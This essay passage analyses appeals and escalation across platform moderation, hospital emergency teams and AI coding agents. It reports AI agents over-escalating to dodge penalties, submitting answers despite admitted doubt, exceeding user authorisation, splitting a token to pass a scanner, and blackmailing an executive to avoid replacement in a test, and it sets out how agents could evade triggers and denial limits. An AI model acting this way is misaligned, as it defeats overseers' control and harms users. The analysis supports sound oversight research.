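Platforms lose little by not responding. Three civil society organisations obtained more than 1,000 decisions from the centre, but the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Meta says it implemented 32% of outside bodies' decisions about Facebook in the first half of 2025. The centre says platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the content in most suspension cases, so the defaults don't prove that platforms are stalling.

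Meta also concedes some cases before the Oversight Board rules. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines a summary decision as one about a post on which Meta changed its mind after the Board selected it. In one example on the Board's site, Meta had left up a comment that Romani people "should not exist", and removed it once the Board raised the appeal. Of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions. Meta would probably have changed its mind about some of the unselected appeals too if it had looked at them again, but the Board doesn't choose cases at random, so we can't estimate how many from its decisions.

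### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

Reversal rates can be misleading. At Facebook, 94% of complaints about cybersecurity removals succeeded, compared with 12% of those about hateful conduct removals, but this gap doesn't by itself show that Facebook's cybersecurity enforcement was far worse.

| Reason for removal | Removals that drew a complaint | Complaints that succeeded | Removals reversed after a complaint |
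| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |

Facebook reversed the same share of removals in both categories. The success rates differ because users contested about one in five hateful-conduct removals but only one in 40 cybersecurity removals. These figures are approximate, since some of the contested removals date from an earlier period.

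The last column isn't an error rate either, because it leaves out wrongful removals that nobody contested, and some of the reversals may themselves be mistakes. Meta audits random samples of its decisions, which could provide an error rate, but the accuracy indicator in its report is the share of automated actions it later reversed, 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram.

In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) explained a similar effect in court cases. Both sides forecast the ruling, and when their forecasts roughly agree, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial. Claims that are obviously strong or obviously weak therefore rarely reach a judge, and trials mostly concern cases close to the legal standard. If both sides have equal stakes and forecast accurately, plaintiffs win about half of the trials, even under a law that strongly favours one side. When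 courts change their standard, the parties settle different cases and the win rate moves back towards half.

The 52% reversal rate at outside bodies probably matches this only by coincidence, because users pay little or nothing to appeal, the two sides don't normally bargain over a settlement, and a platform can ignore a ruling against it. But here too, a change in who appeals can change the reversal rate even if the first layer's decisions stay the same.

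The three organisations' disputes make up about a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided on the merits. The centre overturned the platform in 68% of these disputes, and without them its overall reversal rate would fall from 59% to about 54%.

The choice of reviewer matters as well. Facebook received 306,193 complaints from people who had reported business content, such as advertisements, and removed the content in 803 cases, or 0.3%. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 30 disputes about paid content that platforms had left up, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 15. The centre may receive only strong cases, or Facebook may reject good complaints, but we can't tell which from these two rates.

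### Shavell's model of who appeals

Since people choose which rulings to contest, a designer can try to influence that choice. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) starts from the idea that parties often know whether the first ruling was wrong. A system can use that knowledge by making appeals worthwhile for people with good cases and not for others. A party appeals when

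chance of reversal × gain from reversal > cost of appealing

Suppose the higher layer reverses 70% of the wrong decisions appealed to it and 20% of the right ones, and a reversal is worth 100 to the party that appeals. An appeal is then worth 70 on average to a party the first layer treated wrongly and 20 to one it treated rightly. If appealing costs between 20 and 70, only wrongly treated parties can expect to gain from it. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong.

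| Cost of an appeal | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate | Wrong decisions afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20 | 1,000 | 250 | 25% | 210 |
| Between 20 and 70 | 100 | 70 | 70% | 30 |
| Above 70 | 0 | 0 | None | 100 |

In this example, making appeals very easy more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, because the higher layer corrects 70 mistakes but also reverses 180 correct decisions. When appealing is moderately difficult, the higher layer corrects the same 70 mistakes, reverses no correct decisions, and does a tenth of the work. The reversal rate in that row would be 70% even if only ten of the original decisions had been wrong, so it reflects the arbiter's performance and gives no information about the first layer.

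Real users complain less readily than this. Facebook charges nothing for a complaint, yet users complained about fewer than one in ten removals. The effort of complaining already puts people off, and many probably don't care enough about a lost comment to bother.

Separating the groups also depends on the gap between the 70% and the 20%, which shrinks if an appeal gives the reviewer nothing new to consider. If the chances of reversal were 50% for wrong decisions and 40% for right ones, only a cost between 40 and 50 would separate the groups. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's provisional view that Meta makes it hard for users to explain their objections or supply evidence. Meta denies breaching the DSA. The Oversight Board reports that Meta now lets users add context when they appeal a removal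 for hate speech.

The higher layer also has to keep checking appeals, even when everyone who appeals has a good case. If it granted every appeal to save time, people with bad cases would soon notice and start appealing too.

### People who can't afford to appeal

A fee excludes poor people as well as people with weak cases. A fee of 30 may be trivial to a company but prohibitive to someone whose only income comes from a suspended account. Even among equally wealthy people, one fee can't suit everyone if the amounts at stake vary widely. If good cases have a 70% chance of reversal and bad ones have a 20% chance, a single fee separates them only when the largest gain from winning is less than 3.5 times the smallest.

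A refundable deposit works better. If winners get the deposit back, people with good cases lose it 30% of the time and people with bad cases lose it 80% of the time. Any deposit between 25 and 233 then separates the two groups in the original example, and a single deposit works even when gains differ by a factor of up to nine. A deposit of 30 costs a deserving appellant 9 on average. It still excludes anyone who doesn't have 30, so a designer would also need to waive it or scale it to income.

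The Digital Services Act mostly avoids upfront costs and penalises abuse afterwards. Under Article 21, a user who loses a dispute before an outside body pays the platform's costs only if the user manifestly acted in bad faith. Article 23 restricts only people who keep filing manifestly unfounded complaints. These rules protect poor users but do little to discourage a person with one weak case.

Appeals can also require effort instead of a fee. A form could require the user to identify the disputed rule and explain why it doesn't apply, which takes a minute if the objection is real. This would burden people who write poorly or don't know the language well. Another option is an allowance, such as five free appeals a month. Rich and poor users would get the same number and would have to choose their best cases. This works only if people can't get more appeals by opening new accounts.

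### Volume, repetition and delay

Appealing in bulk isn't necessarily abuse. The three organisations that brought more than 1,000 disputes to Appeals Centre Europe won more often than other users. Another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments around one football match, and the centre found against Meta in all 20 it had reviewed. A simple cap on volume would have shut out some of the best-founded complaints. It therefore makes sense that the test in Article 23 is whether complaints are manifestly unfounded as well as frequent.

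Bulk complainants can benefit even when they lose. Many organisations that use the centre want data about patterns of harmful content as well as the removal of particular posts. In Shavell's model, that extra value makes weak cases worth filing. Weak cases are also worth filing for someone who wants to harass an opponent or delay other cases by flooding reviewers.

A person can also keep appealing until one reviewer agrees. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of reversing a right decision, three attempts raise the chance to 49%. For a wrong decision, three attempts raise it from 70% to 97%. Repeated appeals therefore help people with good cases and people with bad ones, but proportionally they help those with bad cases more. A fee of 40 for each attempt would still deter people with bad cases, because each attempt is worth only 20 to them, but a single fee of 40 covering all three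 attempts would not.

Some repeat appeals come only from impatience or confusion. Duplicates made up 19% of users' appeals on Tumblr in the first half of 2025 and 10% in the second, according to Automattic's *Report Appeals*. In the second half, people who had reported content filed 153 appeals, and 144 of them didn't dispute an earlier decision. Article 21 lets a platform refuse a dispute at an outside body if a dispute about the same content, on the same grounds, has already been decided.

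Delay can be the whole purpose of an appeal. A losing party that benefits from keeping the existing situation in place for another month gets that benefit even if the appeal fails. If the delay is worth 60 in Shavell's example, an appeal is worth 130 to a party with a good case and 80 to a party with a bad one. Without the benefit from delay, a cost of 50 deterred only the party with the bad case, but now it deters neither.

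Who gains from a delay depends on what happens while the dispute is pending. An author whose post is already down has good reason to want a quick ruling. But if a harmful post stays up during a 65-day dispute, its author gains from the delay, because most of the post's views will probably come before the ruling. A designer can remove this incentive to stall by choosing a default that doesn't favour the party asking for review. For example, an AI agent that disputes a block shouldn't be able to carry out the action in the meantime.

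### AI agents that hand over too much

AI agents can also escalate for advantage. If training penalises an agent for mistakes but not for giving work to a person, the agent can improve its score by handing over anything difficult. It doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Shavell's condition then becomes

agent's chance of being wrong × penalty for an error > penalty for handing over

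In the earlier example of Chow's rule, a $5 review and a $20 error gave a threshold of 75%. If the agent's penalty is instead 20 for an error and only 1 for a handover, it will escalate any case where it is less than 95% sure. When it is 90% sure, the organisation spends $5 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $2.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that some models often hand over cases unnecessarily. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-nano escalated about half of its cases, although it was 91% accurate. At that accuracy, 100 handovers prevent at most nine errors, so they are worthwhile only if an error costs at least 11 times as much as a review. More household tasks succeeded with Zhang and colleagues' controller, even though it handed over fewer of them. In Yan's experiment, three of the ten actions a model escalated were within the scope of the user's request.

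None of these results shows that an agent was avoiding a penalty. GPT-5-nano may have underestimated its own ability, and the household agents were following a rule about predicted failure. Yan's escalations were arguably worthwhile, since they included every overreaching action. To test for penalty avoidance, researchers could train copies of the same model with different penalties for errors and handovers, then compare how often the copies escalate equally difficult cases.

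The simplest remedy is to charge the agent the actual cost of a review, which in the example restores the 75% threshold. A designer could instead charge only for handovers that turn out to be unnecessary. That charge would need to be about $6.67, because at 75% confidence the agent pays it three times out of four, or $5 on average.

For this to work, the agent has to record its own answer before it hands over the case, so that someone can check whether that answer was right. The reviewer should rule before seeing it, so as not to be swayed. If the penalty is too high, the agent will keep cases that it should escalate.

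### Why coding agents have retry limits

An agent that has received a denial can rephrase the request or try another route to the same result. Claude Code's auto mode counts denials and stops the agent after three in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic describes the limit as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards something the user wouldn't want. Each denial brings the agent closer to being stopped, which is a useful penalty because an agent has no money to lose.

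A few isolated denials don't mean much. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, include at least one. Three in a row are much stronger evidence of a problem. At auto mode's March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would deny three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times if its errors were independent. But it may keep misreading the same harmless task. Either way, the agent and the classifier persistently disagree, so it makes sense for a person to step in.

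The limit on total denials covers an agent that mixes harmless actions with forbidden ones and so never gets three denials in a row. But a limit of 20 is generous. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the rate for overeager actions in March, an agent would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once before its third denial and a 98% chance before its twentieth.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier that blocks a deletion once will probably block it again if nothing has changed, which makes those figures too high. But the agent receives the reason for each denial and could use it to write a more acceptable request. Lowering the total limit would give the agent fewer chances to do this, but harmless denials would then stop long sessions more often.

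Codex's Auto-review ends a task when total denials reach ten within the last 50 reviews. Older denials drop out of the count, so occasional false alarms don't add up and end a long task. But a patient agent could receive nine denials in every 50 reviews and never reach the limit.

What happens at the limit matters as much as where the limit is set. Claude Code falls back to manual approvals, or ends the process if it has no interface for asking a user. Manual approval may give a persistent agent a more lenient reviewer, since Anthropic's testers blocked few dangerous commands. The approval prompt should therefore show what the classifier blocked and why.

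## How people and AI agents avoid escalation

Appeals and retry limits deal with cases that a reviewer has already judged. Many cases never get that far, because somebody keeps them off the escalation path. This can happen in three ways:

- The user turns the path off, or exempts so many actions that it rarely applies.
- The supervised party, whether a person or an AI agent, acts in a way that sets off no trigger.
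- The first reviewer has a case that meets the trigger but doesn't pass it on.

Each of these lowers *f*, the share of harmful cases that the lower layer flags, because *f* is itself a product:

*f* = share of harmful cases that arise while the path is on × share of those that set off a trigger × share of those that the first reviewer passes on

If each share is 80%, *f* is only 51%. Avoiding escalation doesn't require bad intent. A user may be impatient, a reviewer may think the problem is already being handled, and an agent may not notice that it has anything to ask.

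### Users who switch off approvals

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. Of all users, 62% had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written rules to allow shell commands without a prompt.

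The handwritten rules are more worrying than clicking "don't ask again", which can be harmless, for example if the command only runs a project's tests. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% exempted a whole programming language by allowing any command that begins with a word such as "python" or "node". Since an agent can write any program in Python, exempting the language is nearly the same as allowing everything. Fewer than 2% of users had only narrower rules.

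Some of the bypassed sessions may have been safe, because a user can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do much damage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were sandboxed. Its engineers describe sandboxes as safe but tedious to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring.

People also seem to drop approvals as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, which summarises another Anthropic study, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything about 20% of the time, and that the figure is above 40% by 750 sessions. If the most experienced users also give the agent the most work, the share of actions that nobody approves is higher than the share of users who skip approvals. But these users still supervise the agent, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust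 in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting can work when a task is slowly going wrong, but it is too late once the agent has deleted a database.

OpenAI's staff made similar exemptions. In the most extreme example Trębacz and colleagues mention, a configuration file always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off.

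How much protection a user gives up by bypassing permission checks depends partly on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks that used planted instructions, ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.8% of the time with Auto-review and 19% of the time with Full Access. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed and never with auto mode. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. It also covered only planted instructions, so it doesn't measure the risk of bypassing checks on an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

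### How a stricter trigger can reduce oversight

A designer who worries about missing harmful actions may escalate more cases, but this works only if users leave escalation turned on. Suppose a strict trigger would stop 60% of harmful actions, but half of users turn it off. If harmful actions are spread evenly across users, it stops 30% overall. A looser trigger that would stop only 45%, but that 90% of users keep on, stops 40.5%. The strict trigger stops more only if fewer than about a third of users turn it off.

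The loss is larger if the users who opt out do the riskiest work, and smaller if they are the most careful. It can also continue after the annoyance that caused it has passed. A user who exempts "python" to finish one task also exempts every Python command in later tasks, including those that even a much less sensitive trigger would have escalated.

Auto mode reduces the incentive to opt out by asking the user less often. It also ignores any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. Narrower rules still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode. This seems a sensible compromise, since the broad rules would remove nearly all oversight while the narrower ones remove little.

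The June figures are from before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so fewer sessions may now start without checks. But the change did not affect people who had pinned a different default, probably including some who routinely bypass checks. An organisation can go further by setting the default for all its staff.

### Hospital staff who don't call the emergency team

Hospitals have decades of experience with first reviewers who don't pass cases on. When a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates and meets set criteria, ward staff should call in a rapid-response team, also called a medical emergency team, from intensive care. At one Australian hospital, the criteria included a pulse above 130 or more than 30 breaths a minute, and staff could also call out of concern alone.

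*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team. Emergency calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in those hospitals, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was similar, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the team and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

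One explanation is that staff often didn't use the team. Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Suppose a call prevents half of these bad outcomes. With calls in 30% of cases, the team would prevent 15% of them, and the combined rate would fall from 5.86 to about 4.98. The actual rate of 5.31 isn't far from that, so the trial can't show whether the team was useless or was useful but seldom called. The trial was also weakened because hospitals had only four months to introduce the team, and because the existing cardiac arrest team in the comparison hospitals often did much the same job.

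The 30% figure may also be too low, because it leaves out patients who avoided intensive care thanks to a call. Studies that start from calls have the opposite bias. *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) reports failures to activate the team as required in 22.1% of 285 activations at a Portuguese hospital. That sample excludes patients for whom nobody ever called.

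Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues (2023), in *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients*, avoided both problems by auditing the charts of all patients on 36 Australian wards on randomly selected days. They completed 10,383 audits, each covering one patient for one day. A quarter of the charts contained readings that met the criteria for a call, and staff had made the required call in 26.8% of those. Even when the readings were serious enough for the medical emergency team, staff had made the call in only 31.9% of cases.

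The type of reading made a large difference. The lower level in the table calls for ward doctors and senior nurses, and the higher level for the emergency team. A chart could contain more than one abnormal reading.

| Abnormal reading | Charts with a call, lower level | Charts with a call, higher level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High temperature | 68% | Not listed |
| Low blood pressure | 38% | 22% |
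| Fast heart rate | 26% | 59% |
| Low blood oxygen | 13% | 22% |
| Reduced consciousness | 7% | 57% |

Staff evidently used their own judgement about which readings mattered, and it didn't always follow the hospital's ranking. They called less often for very low blood pressure than for milder cases. Some of that judgement was probably good. In 64% of the charts at the higher level, nurses had recorded at least one intervention of their own, such as giving medication or adjusting oxygen, so a missing call doesn't always mean the patient got no help. If staff had followed the policy every time, they would have made 3.7 times as many calls, which might have overloaded the people responding.

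### Why first reviewers hold cases back

A death at Dandenong Hospital, near Melbourne, shows how several people can recognise a problem without any of them escalating it. Buist, Harrison and colleagues (2007), in *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*, describe a previously healthy man of 47 who for 14 hours after chest surgery in 2001 met the criteria for calling the medical emergency team. The nurses recorded the abnormal readings and called a junior doctor. He or she came promptly and began treatment, so the nurses thought the situation was under control. Four junior doctors were worried about the patient and knew that he met the criteria, but each passed the problem to the next shift or to a more senior ward doctor. All the staff later said that he had looked "too well" for a call.

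Everyone in this account acted, but they did routine work instead of escalating, and each person's response reassured the others. Layers of AI reviewers could fail in the same way, like the guards in Sagan's account of social shirking.

O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues (2021), in *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, reviewed 18 interview and observational studies of hospital staff in seven countries. Staff failed to escalate because of fear, hierarchy, a lack of accountability and the behaviour of the response team, among other things. Overconfidence and lack of confidence were both reasons too. An overconfident nurse thinks no help is needed, while one who lacks confidence may not dare to ask for it. Nurses also worry that a call will turn out to be a false alarm, as the title of a recent study, *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, suggests.

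Chow's rule shows why such worries matter. Suppose an unnecessary call does the hospital 5 units of harm and a missed emergency does 100. Staff should then call whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%. But a nurse who expects a call to bring a rebuke that feels as bad as another 20 units will call only when the chance is above 25%. The expected rebuke makes staff escalate too little, whereas the agents in the last section's example escalated too much because the penalty for handing over was too small.

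### What gets first reviewers to escalate

Telling people about the policy isn't enough, and more intensive support doesn't always help. The audits by Considine and colleagues came from a randomised trial in which facilitators spent six months helping nurses on 18 wards measure vital signs and escalate care. The other 18 wards received only the usual policy documents, staff meetings and notices about online courses. Neither measurement nor escalation differed significantly between the groups six or 12 months later.

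Dandenong reports better results from a longer effort. The hospital taught every new doctor about the emergency team, later using the 2001 death as an example, and trained more senior ward doctors in a simulator. Intensive-care nurses also visited the wards and could refer patients when staff were unsure whether to call. From 2000 to 2005, calls rose by 46% and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions. But there was no comparison group, and doctors may also have written more do-not-resuscitate orders, which could explain some of the fall.

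*Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* reviews deaths in a surgical department between 2010 and 2019. Among the patients who died, the share who had experienced an omission, such as delayed treatment or a late transfer, fell from 40% to 20% after the system was introduced and to 11% after further development. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other improvements in care may have contributed.

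Another approach is to let other people bypass the first reviewer. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after staff at an English hospital failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can now request an urgent review by a different team. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) gives the results to February 2026.

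| Caller | Calls | Calls that helped identify acute deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital staff | 1,781 | 61% |
| Patients, families and others | 10,520 | 28% |
| Total | 12,301 | 33% |

Staff made better-targeted calls, but patients and families accounted for nearly three quarters of the deteriorations that the calls identified. About 6,000 of the calls that didn't identify a deterioration still led staff to resolve problems such as delayed medication or poor communication. Trained staff used the helpline even though they already had ordinary ways to escalate. The main limitation is access, since only 32% of the public knew about the rule in a September 2025 survey, and people with more education were four times as likely to know.

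An AI system could have a similar bypass. If only the first layer can send cases to the arbiter, no one can challenge its mistakes in time. Letting a user, a second agent or a separate monitor send a case straight to the arbiter provides another chance to catch them. This makes the queue longer, and the designer would need to make sure that the people most affected know the route exists.

### Do AI agents ask when they should?

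An AI agent is often its own first reviewer, since it has to decide whether to continue or ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* on 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries, each with three to five important facts removed or obscured. For instance, one task asked about "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent could get a missing fact by asking a simulated person, but only if its question addressed that gap. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

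The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them. It also gives the share of gaps that the model asked about.

| Model | Database tasks: facts supplied → must ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks: facts supplied → must ask | Gaps asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% → 5% | 14% | 67% → 2% | 24% |
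| GPT-5.4 | 86% → 17% | 23% | 67% → 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 35% | 59% | 85% → 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 39% | 61% | 69% → 9% | 35% |

The steep drop in completed tasks makes the agents' behaviour look worse than it was, because an agent had to fill every gap to complete a task. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps will ask about all four only 14% of the time. The last column is a better guide to oversight, but it still shows that on software tasks, every model proceeded without asking about most of what it needed to know.

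The reasons differed between models. The GPT models usually didn't notice the gap and worked confidently from a wrong assumption. Claude noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. An escalation rule based on an agent's doubt would miss the GPT failures, because there was no doubt to detect. It might catch Claude's if a monitor read the reasoning and decided whether to escalate.

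Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions by rewarding those that addressed a real gap and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model also completed more tasks, and training on database tasks improved its performance on software tasks. Newer models may have improved too, since the tested ones date from early 2026 or before. Digital Watch reports that in real use Claude Code pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, though frequent questions aren't necessarily the right ones.

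An agent can also ask too much. In tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, Llama 3.3 70B was so cautious that its estimated threshold for acting was above 100% accuracy. A model's size didn't predict how readily it escalated, so a designer has to measure this before deployment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that the right choice depends on how busy the person is. In its model, an agent missing a fact can search for it or ask, and the best policy chooses based on how many searches have failed. An agent that searches once more before interrupting a busy person isn't avoiding oversight.

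### Agents that exceed their authority

Agents may need to ask users for permission as well as for missing facts. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. They built 286 tasks from 44 real incidents. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts sensitive code there from the user's account. The software didn't block such actions, and the agent could ask a simulated user at any time.

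Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). More than a third of the overstepping occurred in tasks where the forbidden action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. An escalation trigger based on severity would probably miss most of those actions, even though the user had not agreed to them.

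Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of those where they didn't. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, the surrounding software, reasoning effort and the subject of the task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may both ask more and overstep less in runs where they are more cautious. If asking did cause the whole difference, getting agents to ask every time would reduce overstepping from 19.2% of runs to 14.0%, or by about a quarter. To reduce it further, agents would also have to ask about the right thing and follow the answer.

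### Staying below the trigger

The agents in these tests mostly failed to ask because they misjudged the situation. An agent that understood what triggers escalation and avoided it would be more worrying. It could choose a route the rules don't cover, divide an action into harmless-looking parts, or describe the action misleadingly. People can do the same. OpenAI's long-running model did something similar when it split an authentication token to get past a scanner, although it may not have intended to deceive anyone.

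Better triggers help, particularly ones that examine a whole session instead of one action at a time. But every fixed trigger leaves some actions uncovered, and an agent that can predict the trigger can look for them. Auto-review, for example, never examines actions inside the sandbox. Designers can also make escalation more attractive to the agent.

Gomez (2025) tested this idea in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, using a simulated dilemma from earlier research by Anthropic. An AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and discovers a secret it could use to blackmail an executive. Without any safeguard, ten models blackmailed the executive in about 39% of runs on average. When they had an escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1%.

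This is stronger evidence than the association between asking and overstepping, because Gomez changed the channel and kept the dilemma the same. The size of the effect suggests many of the models chose a harmful action partly because they had no acceptable way to object. The guarantee may be important, since a channel that only passes on a complaint wouldn't stop the replacement in the meantime. But Gomez tested a single artificial scenario with an obvious conflict, and models may behave differently when they suspect a test. The channel also can't help an agent that doesn't realise it should escalate, which was the usual problem in HiL-Bench, or one that expects an independent reviewer to say no.

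As with appeals, an agent could use a guaranteed pause just to delay decisions it dislikes. The agent would gain less from a frivolous objection if the pause lasted a short, fixed time and applied to its own actions as well as the disputed decision.

### Auditing the cases that never went up

The most direct check on avoidance is to review a random sample of cases that nobody escalated. This doesn't depend on a trigger, a willing first reviewer or an agent that asks. Considine and colleagues' study used this method and found almost 2,000 charts with a trigger but no call.

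Suppose that auditors check *n* random cases and find no harmful ones. If a share *p* of all unescalated cases is harmful, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose auditors check *n* unescalated cases and find none harmful. The largest harmful share *p* still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that gives a 5% chance of finding none. For small *p*, this is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. To conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 unescalated cases is harmful, an organisation needs to audit 3,000 of them and find none harmful. If the auditors find one harmful case, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630 for 3,000 audits.

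The rule assumes that auditors recognise every harmful case. If they catch only a share *s* of them, the bound becomes

3 ÷ (*n* × *s*)

The table compares a perfect auditor with one that catches 89%, like auto mode's classifier in Anthropic's experiment, and one that catches 13.6%, like the human testers.

| Audits with nothing found | Perfect auditor | Auditor catches 89% | Auditor catches 13.6% |
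| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.074% |

An auditor who works like the testers would need about 22,000 audits to establish the 1 in 1,000 bound. An organisation is therefore better off paying for a few thorough audits than for many quick ones, unless thoroughness raises the cost per audit proportionally more than it raises the catch rate. It can estimate *s* with planted cases, as it would for any other reviewer.

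Even a bound of 1 in 1,000 can be weak when harm is rare. Suppose an escalation path flags 10 harmful actions in every 10,000, and 3,000 perfect audits of the remaining actions find nothing. Up to ten more harmful actions per 10,000 could still have gone unflagged, so the path might be catching only half of all harmful actions. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 audits. Only a model could do that many, and it might share blind spots with the model that let the harmful actions through. People could audit a smaller sample to check for this.

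Auditors can get more from their time by sampling some cases more heavily, such as those that scored just below a trigger. If these make up a tenth of unescalated cases, 3,000 audits of them that find no problems limit the problems missed in this group to 1 in 10,000 of all unescalated cases. But these audits give no information about the other nine tenths, where the cases of an agent that had learned to avoid the trigger would probably be. Some audits should therefore be drawn at random from all unescalated cases.

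An audit's sample has to support the claim made from it. Auditing 100 actions from each of 30 sessions gives 3,000 audits, but if the actions of an agent in a session tend to be all safe or all harmful, the sample is closer to 30 independent audits. The sample also has to include users who bypass approvals, or the audit will miss the sessions with the least oversight. Including them may be difficult when they are outside customers. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to share data, which may not be typical.

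An audit also needs records that the supervised party can't edit. Considine and colleagues could find calls for help that nobody made because nurses had recorded at least one vital sign every eight hours in 91.6% of the audits, whether or not anyone called. An auditor who relied on an AI agent's own summary of its work would miss whatever the agent left out.

Random audits can discourage deliberate avoidance as well as measure it, because an agent can't predict which cases auditors will check. If auditors check 1% of actions and an agent takes 200 hidden harmful ones, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be checked. If the auditors recognize only 13.6% of the harmful actions they check, the chance of discovery falls to 24%. A single irreversible action would still usually go undetected, and even if an audit caught it, that would be too late to stop it.

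The organisation then has to act on what its audits find. Buist and colleagues credit part of Dandenong's improvement to telling staff promptly about calls they should have made, especially when the patient came to harm. For an AI system, a missed case could lead to a new trigger or become a training example for the first reviewer. If audits keep finding missed cases in sessions where users had turned approvals off, interrupting those users less may be the better remedy.

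## How a single final ruling concentrates error

Many of the cases that reach a final arbiter are alike, so an arbiter who gets one of them wrong may get all of them wrong. This doesn't have to change the average number of errors, but it can make the worst outcome much worse.

Suppose 1,000 similar cases need a ruling. If a different reviewer judges each one, and each independently errs 2% of the time, they will make about 20 errors. The chance of more than 40 is about 1 in 50,000. Now suppose one arbiter sets a rule for all 1,000 cases, and the rule has a 2% chance of being wrong for the whole class. The average is still 20 errors (0.02 × 1,000), but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

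Most arbiters fall somewhere between these extremes. For *n* cases, an error rate of *p* and a correlation of ρ between the errors on any two cases, the standard deviation (roughly, how far the number of errors tends to fall from its average) is

√[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)]

| Correlation between errors | Average number of errors | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
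| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the spread ten times as wide.

If every error does the same damage, the single ruling is no worse on average. It is worse if 1,000 errors do more than 50 times as much damage as 20. For example, a company might be able to restore 20 wrongly deleted databases from backups within a day but not survive the loss of 1,000.

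One advantage of a single rule is that its mistakes are easier to find. If 2% of rulings are wrong at random, a check of ten will find no errors 82% of the time, whereas if the rule itself is wrong, all ten will be wrong. Noticing this and correcting the rule after 100 cases cuts the average number of errors from 20 to 2. Concentration is therefore most dangerous when nobody checks the rule, or when even one error is intolerable.

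### The Tumbler Ridge case

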